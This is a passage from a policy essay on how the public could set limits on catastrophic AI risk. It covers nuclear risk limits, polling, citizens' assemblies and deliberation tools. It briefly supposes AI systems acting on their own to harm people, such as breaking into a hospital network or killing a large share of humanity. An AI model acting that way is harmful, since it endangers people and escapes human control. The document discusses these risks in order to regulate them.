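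ONR limits both societal risk, meaning the risk of mass deaths, and the risk to each individual, so a benefit to millions doesn't excuse exposing one neighbour to a high risk. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a founder of modern risk analysis, thought that autocracies and armies rely too heavily on societal risk, while democracies consider both. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* draws on him to argue that American AI policy is drifting towards the autocratic approach. Its warning against accepting deaths for national advantage is fair, but it isn't a reason to drop societal limits.

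### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", published in *Science* in 1969, Starr also tried to estimate how much risk people accept, using the risks that American society already lived with. For activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electric power, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the monetary value of the benefits. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them.

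Given this finding, the danger that climbers or smokers accept is not a good guide to what the public would accept from AI, because they choose their risks and nobody can opt out of extinction. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, makes a similar distinction on a smaller scale. Its upper limit on risk for workers, who are paid and can leave, is ten times its limit for the public.

Starr's method has serious weaknesses. It assumes that people accept whatever risks they currently bear, but they may not know about a risk or be able to avoid it. Applied to AI, it would count today's level of danger as accepted merely because companies are already taking that risk. Otway and Cohen reworked his figures in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how they were calculated.

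Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues took a more direct approach in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most current risks were too high, which is evidence against the idea that society had accepted them. They would tolerate more risk for greater benefits, as Starr believed, but how much more also depended on other features of the risk, such as how familiar it was and how much they dreaded it. Imposed risks are often also unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, so some of the effect Starr attributed to choice may have come from dread. The sample was small and far from typical. But both accounts suggest that people would want a strict limit on the risk of AI catastrophe, because it is imposed, unfamiliar and dreaded.

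### Per year, per model or in total

People can't judge a yearly risk limit without knowing how many years it will apply. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is 1 − (1 − r)^T. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1 in 1 million adds up to about 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10,000 to about 1%, and 1 in 1,000 to about 9.5%. Someone who thinks a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 sounds safe might feel differently about a nearly 10% chance of catastrophe within a century.

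The danger from AI may also be concentrated in a short period. Suppose a project lasts a year, carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe and creates no danger afterwards. Averaged over a century, the risk is 1 in a million a year, which seems to meet the stricter nuclear limit, but during the project it is a hundred times higher. ONR doesn't let an operator justify a period of heightened risk solely by its short duration or solely by averaging the risk over a longer time. It also tells inspectors to be wary of operators who keep extending the period, which AI companies in a race might well be tempted to do.

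Some industries limit the risk of each use instead. American aviation guidance, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, sets a maximum probability of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, that rate allows one such failure every twenty years. Similarly, if each new AI model were allowed a 1-in-a-million risk and companies released 50 models in a year, the total risk would be about 1 in 20,000. A limit per model is easier to enforce, because each developer can see what it has to do. But to control the total risk, someone would have to divide it among developers, much as governments do with pollution permits.

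### Added risk and total risk

AI developers increasingly assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. This is sensible for a single decision, because withholding a model protects nobody if a would-be attacker can already get the same help from a search engine or a rival's model.

The problem is the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If every company uses what is already available as its baseline, the baseline rises with each release. Suppose a rule allows each generation of models to be up to 10% more dangerous than the last. The danger could be 2.6 times the original level after ten generations and 6.7 times after twenty, even if every release complied with the rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling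 frog" effect, in which the total risk grows without anyone noticing.

Comparisons of this kind can work where the baseline is stable. European transport regulation uses a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones, and passengers can compare a new railway system with a century of railway accidents. For AI, one answer is to fix the baseline at a particular date, perhaps before general-purpose models existed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial by comparing it with appropriate base cases. This helps to decide about one model, but a public that cares about survival has to limit the total risk. Regulators could then use marginal risk to decide which developers must do the most to keep the total within that limit.

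### What safety is worth

The limits described so far do not depend on what safety costs. Economists usually account for cost with cost-benefit analysis, in which a government adopts a policy if its benefits, measured in money, exceed its costs. They value a reduced risk of death by what people would pay for it. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average, and that sum is called the value of a statistical life.

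In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the interests of people alive now, already supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. Some philosophers argue for preventing extinction because the future could contain an enormous number of people. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk.

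The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a programme would cut the risk of death for 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, by 0.1 percentage points. On average it saves

340,000,000 × 0.001 = 340,000 lives,

and at $13 million each, that is worth about $4.4 trillion. A government that spent a tenth of this sum would get a bargain, provided that the programme worked. The calculation leaves out everyone abroad, so the full benefit of preventing a global catastrophe would be larger.

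This is a strong argument that serious spending on AI safety can be justified without a commitment to distant generations. The exact figure is less reliable. It comes to $13,000 for every American, or $52,000 for a family of four, and many families couldn't pay that. Economists mostly infer the value of a statistical life from how people respond to much smaller risks, such as the extra pay they accept for slightly dangerous jobs, and the method clearly fails for large ones. By the same method, cutting the risk by ten percentage points would be worth $440 trillion, more than ten years of American output. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, and that it deals poorly with public goods and with harms that are hard to quantify.

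The same arithmetic can also justify taking a risk. If faster AI development were worth $13,000 to each person, that benefit would offset an additional 1-in-1,000 chance of everyone's death. Most people would probably find that a terrible trade. A fixed upper limit like ONR's would rule out such a risk in all but exceptional circumstances, however large the benefits. Cost-benefit analysis seems better suited to deciding how much to spend on safety below such a limit than to setting the limit itself.

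Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy is democratically unacceptable if it costs far more than the total citizens are willing to pay for their own safety and, out of altruism, for future generations. This is because an elected government couldn't adopt such a policy and keep it in place, and because it would be wrong to impose it. The claim covers only policies that exceed what citizens would pay by both a large factor and a large absolute amount, which answers the objection that governments often pass wasteful safety rules without anyone calling them undemocratic. It also leaves people free to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about the future.

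The claim is plausible for public spending, but less so for rules about what companies may do. Asking what people would pay to avoid a danger assumes that they already have to live with it. The argument from consent holds that people are entitled to a say before others put them at risk. If so, it makes more sense to ask what they would want in return for allowing the risk. People usually name a much higher sum when asked this. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so it gives richer people more weight than an equal vote would.

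With these choices made, an answerable question might be "Over the next twenty years, what is the highest chance you would accept of all AI systems together killing at least a tenth of humanity, if the technology also brought large improvements in medicine and income?" This specifies the harm, the period, the systems covered and the benefits. People could reasonably answer "zero", but that would mean giving up any AI development that carried even a tiny risk of this harm.

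### When the estimates disagree

A limit on risk is of little use unless someone can tell whether AI exceeds it, and estimates of the risk differ widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' median was 3%. Individual researchers have publicly given figures from below 0.01% to above 90%. No forecaster has a record of predicting extinctions against which to check these estimates. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) points out that even the nuclear industry has little experience of rare, severe accidents to learn from.

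Still, the disagreement matters only when the limit falls between the two estimates. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate is about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' is about 1 in 2,600. ONR's upper limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the public adopted that limit for extinction, AI would exceed it on either estimate, so the public wouldn't need to decide which group was right. It would need to decide if it chose a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, because AI would exceed that only on the experts' estimate.

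One response is to work with the whole range of estimates. Raman and colleagues expect estimates for new kinds of catastrophe to suggest "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. But a regulator still has to decide, and how it combines the estimates can determine the result. If three experts put a risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the middle estimate is 1 in 10,000 and the average is about 1 in 300. The average depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, while the middle estimate would be the same even if that expert had said nine in ten. Choosing between them is partly a decision about how cautious to be, so the public has a claim to make that decision. It could, for example, require that the limit hold even on the estimates of the most worried tenth of experts. Planners can also test policies against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably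 well in all of them. Ziosi and colleagues say that this method is common in climate and disaster planning but largely untested for frontier AI.

Capability thresholds remove the need to estimate a probability when making a decision, because a laboratory can test what a model can do. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation similarly turns acceptable risk into a pass-or-fail test of how many people live around a proposed reactor, according to *Too Close To Home* (Stephenson Harwood, 2026). Developers can tell whether a site passes, but the formula assumes that nobody takes protective measures after an accident. Capability thresholds have a comparable weakness, because the harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well the safeguards work.

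Suppose, for illustration, that the public accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that someone uses an AI model to kill a thousand people. If a hundred people a year try, and safeguards stop 99 of them from getting the model's help, the remaining person can have at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of success. If safeguards stop only 90, the other ten can each have at most a 1-in-a-million chance. The threshold for dangerous capability must therefore be ten times stricter in the second case, even though the model and the public's limit are the same. Researchers have begun to build detailed versions of this calculation. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that splits an attack into steps, estimates how much AI helps with each and adds up the results. Its developers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk.

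Another response is to put the burden of proof on the developer, as British law does with nuclear operators. Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is unclear. When Anthropic could show neither that its models' biological risk was low nor that it was high, the company decided what to do. Under a nuclear-style rule, it would have had to hold the models back until there was a convincing case that they were safe. Raman and colleagues recommend this kind of "affirmative safety" approach. But the developer shouldn't choose who assesses its case. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external audits of AI systems, the company selected and paid the assessor, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

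The burden of proof can also be impossible to meet. By a standard rule of statistics, *n* years without an accident give 95% confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in a million from experience alone would take three million years without an accident. Nuclear engineers instead model how components fail and how the failures combine, but nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to do the same with much confidence. A strict burden of proof might therefore amount to a ban, and the public should know this before voting for such a burden. Even where operators can meet the burden, it may keep growing. According to a report quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, the British duty to keep reducing risk can work as a "ratchet", requiring improvements even when the benefits are negligible. ONR's lower limit is meant to prevent this, and rules for AI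 would need a similar limit.

The last response is precaution, which means acting against a serious danger before there is proof of it. Raman and colleagues favour "good, not perfect" thresholds now and advise erring on the side of safety. The best argument for this is that people can reverse a delay but not an extinction. But delay could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths, or about 1 in 14,000 of the world's population. If we count only people now alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 14,000. On the AI experts' estimate of that chance, the delay would have to remove only about a four-hundredth of the risk, and on the superforecasters', about a fiftieth. For someone who puts the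 risk at 1 in 10,000, it would have to remove almost three-quarters.

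## How to find out what the public accepts

Polls are the cheapest way to learn what the public accepts, and pollsters asked Americans and Australians about AI many times in 2025 and 2026. The results were very similar on the pace of development and on regulation. We learn much less from them about how much danger people would tolerate, partly because few pollsters have asked and partly because most respondents have had little reason to think about it.

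### What the polls find

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found 64% saying "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share saying "too fast" is almost the same in both polls. The October answers add up to 99%, so hardly anyone was recorded as unsure, and some people who weren't sure may have chosen "about right" instead.

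Regulation is about as popular. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both majorities included most Democrats, most independents and most Republicans.

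CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 2026. Most respondents worried about AI models acting on their own and harming people, and wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to end it. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with slowing down unless China slows down too.

These polls are evidence against the claim that companies are moving at the speed the public wants. They are less clear about who the public wants to set that speed. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both government and industry, to regulate AI. Gallup found that majorities support government regulation and testing by independent experts. If asked to choose, the public might therefore give much of the work to experts. That would still be democratic control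 if voters or their representatives set the experts' goals and could replace them.

### How wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In a series of questions, respondents had to pick one of two policies after reading the argument against regulation. In September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligent programs. It had 68% support, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

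| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| Support or oppose the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% to 25% in support |

A campaigner could cite one real poll to say that two-thirds of voters want a ban, or another to say that only a fifth do. The results are compatible because many people seem to prefer standards but would accept a ban if the alternative were nothing. A yes-or-no question about one bill can't show that preference, so the options a poll offers largely determine what the public appears to want.

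People also agree to several policies at once. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that Bryson Gillette, a consulting firm, ran in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superhuman AI. Nearly three-quarters favoured slow and heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause, so more than a third must have favoured both. Someone could consistently want a pause now and careful development later, but a legislature would have to know which to do first.

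Answers to questions about extinction depend even more on wording. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI, and 34% now name AI, robots or computers. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans directly in October 2026, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), only 25% of 3,543 Australians thought AI presented "a risk" of extinction within twenty years. Anyone who puts the chance above zero should agree with that if they take the wording literally. Most people evidently don't take it literally, so nobody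 can convert the answers into probabilities.

### Low salience and little information

A person can have an opinion about AI without caring much about the issue. Shortly before the November 2026 US midterms, the Associated Press and NORC asked registered voters what Congress should treat as a high priority. According to the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about eight in ten chose the cost of living, seven in ten the war with Iran, and four in ten new laws on AI. Politicians can therefore ignore a two-thirds majority for regulation without losing many votes, as long as most of that majority votes on other issues.

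Voters care about the parts of AI they can see. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities, and that the issue was a major factor for more than half. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children were the most mobilising, while those about existential risk were the least mobilising in every demographic group. Public pressure may therefore produce strict rules on data centres and chatbots for children, but hardly any on the danger of extinction.

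Respondents also know little about the institutions involved. Of the 2,010 Australians surveyed for the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), only 9% had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. This matters more for questions about whether current rules are adequate than for questions about acceptable risk, because most people have never come across the rules.

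### How much risk people say they would tolerate

The closest thing to a poll on how much catastrophic risk people would tolerate is a survey of 933 Australians by Noetel's team at the University of Queensland, described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Four-fifths would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and twenty extra years of life. 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight.

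These answers are hard to reconcile. If the people who didn't refuse the 1% risk would accept it, and everyone answered both questions, then at least 44% of the sample would accept that risk and also expect AI to be as safe as an airliner. Someone who took a thousand flights would run a total risk of about 1 in 30,000, which is three hundred times smaller than 1%. Perhaps people were thinking of everyday AI products when they answered the question about aviation. They may also have relaxed their standards when Noetel's team offered them something in return for the risk.

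Their willingness to wait is easier to defend. If, as before, advanced AI would prevent one in a hundred deaths, or 600,000 a year, a ten-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points would save about 37 million lives on average. Even a fifty-year delay, with 30 million more deaths, would save slightly more lives than it lost.

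Noetel wants stricter regulation, and his headline figure of 4,000 needs careful interpretation. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so the figure implies an average of 600,000 deaths a year from AI. That average covers many possible futures, most of them without a catastrophe. The answers about the 1% risk are more useful. Half of the respondents would reject a risk of that size even for enormous benefits. Noetel reports that expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 higher, between 2% and 12%. But the answers don't show whether those respondents would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, which a regulator would need to know.

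### Why ask a hundred people instead of thousands

A citizens' assembly gives up the large sample in order to give each member time. The cost in precision is easy to calculate. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With *p* at 50%, the margin of error is 3 points for 1,000 people, 10 points for 100 and 15 points for 40. If 55 members of an assembly of 100 voted for a strict limit on AI risk, support in the whole population could easily be below half. The formula also assumes that everyone invited takes part, which never happens.

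A citizens' assembly makes a poor opinion poll because the sample is small and its members stop being typical once they have spent a weekend studying the question. The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, sees this change as the purpose of the exercise, because the result estimates what the public would think if it had good conditions for thinking about the issue. A person who disagrees with an assembly on AI risk has reason to take its conclusion seriously if people like them heard the best arguments on each side and changed their minds. If the evidence was one-sided, they no longer have that reason, and the small sample doesn't give them another.

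### The Swiss assembly of November 2025

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents each step of a recent assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. The centre, part of a federal technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and funded it jointly with a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such processes, designed and facilitated it.

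An assembly begins with a mandate, which states the question and what will happen to the answer. The French government, for example, asked its climate convention of 150 residents how to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. No government commissioned EPFL's assembly, and its mandate was much wider. The organisers wanted to learn participants' perceptions, concerns and expectations, and then have them write proposals for politicians and society.

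The organisers then chose participants by sortition. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. The organisers sent a questionnaire to all of them, and 734 people replied, of whom 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then ran a lottery among these volunteers, weighted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political position. When someone dropped out, they drew a replacement the same way, until they had 40 people.

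| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Political left (0–3 on a scale of 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Political right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the respondents. The lottery corrected part of this difference, but it couldn't correct for traits that nobody measured. Only one person in forty on the original list volunteered, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew little about AI. The 19 women and 21 men who attended were therefore probably more interested in the subject than the general public.

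They met for four full days, on 1, 2, 15 and 16 November. On the first day they agreed on rules for discussion, such as balanced speaking time. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave them an introduction to AI that covered its history, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, discussed digital sovereignty, security and regulation with them.

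The second day began with an exercise to make members aware that some people speak more than others. Salathé returned to take questions with Olga Baranova of the Swiss organisation CH++. Small groups then listed the issues that mattered to them, and a preference vote narrowed these to eight clusters. On the third day members merged and cut the clusters to five and formed a working group for each. The groups drafted proposals on the last day. All 40 members debated the drafts and settled disagreements by vote, while the facilitators edited the text on a large screen.

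### What the Swiss members recommended

The assembly adopted 20 proposals by its own count, although the English text lists 19. Members wanted a federal office for AI, lasting public funding for AI research, and legislation with an independent body to audit ethical compliance. They proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, a label to certify human work, a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work, and a task force against cybercrime. Other proposals dealt with public education, and with sport and culture as a counterweight to life online. Members also issued a general message under the motto "good servant, bad master", asking for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

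None of this specifies how much catastrophic risk Switzerland or anyone else should accept, even though many people surveyed beforehand were worried about dangerous AI. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were that concerned about jobs. Asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, about four in ten chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. Seven in ten wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly, and one in ten trusted technology companies to develop it responsibly.

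The most likely explanation is that nobody asked. Members had four days to cover all of AI, and the topics listed for Salathé's introduction didn't include catastrophic risk. Switzerland also can't control what American and Chinese developers do, so members may have concentrated on what their own government could change. A government that wants a risk limit from an assembly has to put the question in the mandate and reserve most of the assembly's time for it.

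The EPFL AI Center may also have influenced the outcome. It organised, hosted and helped to fund the assembly, and supplied the main expert, Salathé. The assembly then recommended more research funding and named EPFL as an example. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could judge whether Salathé seemed fair more easily than whether he left out something another speaker would have raised. Still, survey respondents already trusted universities more than any other institution, so members might have proposed the funding anyway.

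### A government panel and a company's exercise

Belgium's government convened a panel on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected residents met over three weekends between February and April. Unlike the Swiss panel, they were advising a government that had asked for their views, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act in December 2023. The members could say in general terms what they expected of later European policy, but they couldn't change the main law on AI. It is hard to trace any particular decision to their work.

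Anthropic took a very different approach in its 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment, which it ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Roughly 1,000 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes online, but they didn't discuss the statements with each other or hear from experts. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a set of principles, trained an experimental model on them, and found that about half of the ideas overlapped with the principles its own staff had written. It later used one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

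In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test methods for collecting democratic input. In early 2024, it announced its own team to continue the work. Like Anthropic's exercise, the programme concerned how models should behave.

Anthropic's effort involved the least deliberation of these, but its effect is the easiest to trace. The company owned the model, so it could act on the result the next day, whereas the Swiss and Belgian members had to hope that a legislature would listen. But a developer can easily follow a rule about disability, while a limit on catastrophic risk might force it to delay a product. No company has yet asked the public to set such a limit.

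### Does deliberation change minds?

Deliberation often changes people's opinions. In 1994 Fishkin, with Robert Luskin and Roger Jowell, brought about 300 British residents together for a weekend to discuss crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%, and participants answered factual questions better at the end than at the start. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues gathered 523 American voters for a long weekend and compared them with a control group of 844 who stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply, while the control group changed little. Without the control group, nobody could rule out that the news had changed everyone's mind.

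Evidence specific to AI is more limited. In the Swiss exit survey, which 39 members completed, respondents reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The EPFL AI Center describes the change as statistically significant, but there was no control group.

An event in the United States had the opposite effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to Harvard in March 2026 for a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The event also included a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

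The Harvard audience was self-selected, as its starting estimate of 50% suggests, and it attended a single event, not an assembly. But Swiss residents came to like AI more after listening to the head of an AI research centre, and the Harvard audience came to fear it more after listening to a man who expects AI to kill everyone. Both groups may have learned something true, but an assembly on acceptable risk could easily reach either conclusion, depending on whom its organisers invited to speak.

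### How deliberation goes wrong

The usual remedy for biased framing is to balance the speakers, which is difficult when experts disagree about what balance would be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of AI researchers gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Organisers who followed that survey would give the worried researchers two of every five speaking places. But the paper found that experts who knew the least about AI safety were the least concerned. Worried researchers should therefore get more places if knowledge causes concern, but not if people study AI safety because they were already worried.

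Organisers can partly avoid this problem by letting the opposing sides choose their own speakers and check each other's briefing papers for errors. Members could also call witnesses. Several assemblies could consider the same question separately, with different organisers and speakers. If three of them chose limits near 1 in 100,000, the result would be far more convincing than one assembly's vote. If one chose 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10 million, a government would know that the outcome depended on the process. Running several assemblies would cost more, but not much compared with what is at stake.

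Selective attendance can distort the discussion as well as the vote. Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, discuss issues such as climate change in groups with one another, and had residents of conservative Colorado Springs do the same. Both sets of groups became more extreme and more uniform in their views. Mixed groups can protect against this, but small assemblies can't always form them. Of the 37 Swiss members who gave their political position, three placed themselves on the right, so at least two of the five working groups had none of those three.

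Some people also talk more than others. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker studied 94 groups of five people who had to decide how to distribute money. Women spoke much less than their share when they were a minority in a group that decided by majority vote. The gap disappeared when the group had to decide unanimously, or when most of its members were women. So the decision rule and who is placed in each group affect whose views count, even when everyone has an equal vote. The Swiss facilitators took some care over this, and members rated respect in the discussions at 10.1 out of 11. Recording how long each person spoke and comparing members' private views with the final text would be a better check.

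### What an assembly should decide

Assemblies are well suited to setting a tolerance for risk, more so than to some other decisions about AI, because it requires people to weigh safety against medicine, income and other goods, and it doesn't have to be done immediately. An assembly's members could hear estimates of both the risks and the benefits, then answer the previous section's question about the highest acceptable chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity over twenty years.

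The members would then have to combine their answers. As with experts' estimates, one extreme figure can dominate an average. Suppose five people choose limits of zero, 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 450, but the median is 1 in 100,000. If each person prefers limits closer to their own choice, the median would also beat any other number in a majority vote, because three of the five would prefer it to anything looser and three would prefer it to anything stricter. An assembly should therefore use the median for a numerical limit and publish the full spread of answers to show how much its members disagreed.

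An assembly is poorly suited to diagnosing an incident. If an AI system breaks into a hospital's network, someone has to establish within hours what it did and whether it is still active. This takes specialists and often requires access to details that would help the next attacker. Forty residents who need two weekends to choose their priorities are too slow for this and are unlikely to have the training.

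Emergencies also call for choices about values, such as whether to shut down a service that millions of people use. An assembly can't meet in time to make these choices, but it could decide in advance what officials may do and for how long, so that officials could act quickly without setting their own limits.

Assemblies could help again after the event, by judging whether companies and officials had kept to the agreed limits. Juries do something similar when they hear technical evidence from experts and decide whether a person acted reasonably. The assemblies would need independent investigators, because otherwise they could judge only what the developer chose to tell them. Choosing new members would also help, since people who had set a limit might be reluctant to admit it was a bad one.

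This division of labour is sensible, but an assembly that sets a risk limit still needs experts' estimates. Without them, members might unknowingly choose a limit that bans all AI development or one that allows everything. Before they vote, they should see what each proposed limit would ban or allow under both high and low estimates.

### AI tools for deliberation

Software can let more people take part than the few dozen who fit in a room. Anthropic's exercise used Polis, an open-source program in which participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The program groups people who vote alike and then identifies statements that are popular in every group. It also shows when a statement with 60% support overall has almost none in one group, which a simple count would not show. But participants can't reply to one another, so they don't have to answer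 objections.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built by researchers at Google DeepMind to take the place of a human mediator. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts many possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects the statement that would win an election if members voted as predicted. Members then criticise that statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

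Tessler and colleagues tested a system that uses a language model to draft compromise statements. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, including a virtual assembly of 200 whom organisers had selected to resemble the population. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. This is good evidence that a language model can draft compromises at least as well as the mediators in the study. It is weaker evidence that the resulting decisions are good, because a statement can win approval by being vague. Almost everyone would approve of "AI should be developed safely", but members could agree to it without noticing that some of them would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe and others only one in a million, and the statement would leave that disagreement unresolved.

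Using an AI company's model to summarise a debate about how far to restrict AI companies also creates a conflict of interest. Even if nobody intended to mislead, the summary could soften the harshest criticism or omit an argument that only a few people made, and someone who read only the summary couldn't tell. The Swiss members deliberated without AI and made a point of saying so in their report.

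The tools seem safest where people can check the output against the original. A model can translate, sort thousands of written submissions by topic, or help a member find a passage in the evidence. If it drafts a summary, the people whose views it summarises should be able to correct it, and organisers should publish the full submissions so others can repeat the analysis with a different model. An assembly on catastrophic risk has only about a hundred members and a few numbers to agree on, so it could do the rest of its work with human facilitators and a secret ballot.

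## How to turn a public decision into binding rules

Suppose a citizens' assembly decides that the yearly chance of AI killing a million people must stay below 1 in 100,000. Developers don't have to obey this limit until someone with legal power adopts it, and every way of adopting it gives other people a chance to change it.

The most direct route is a statute. Elected representatives vote on the limit and set penalties for breaking it, and voters know whom to blame if the law is bad. But legislators can't foresee every technical detail, so they often set the aim and leave an agency to write the detailed rules, usually after inviting public comments. The agency can then change a test for dangerous capabilities without waiting for a new law. If the aim is vague, though, the agency also decides how much risk is acceptable.

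In the United States, a vague aim also makes the agency's rules easier to overturn in court. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political significance. A rule that could stop a company from training its next model would very probably raise such a question. Congress would therefore do better to write the limit into the statute and let the agency decide how to test for it.

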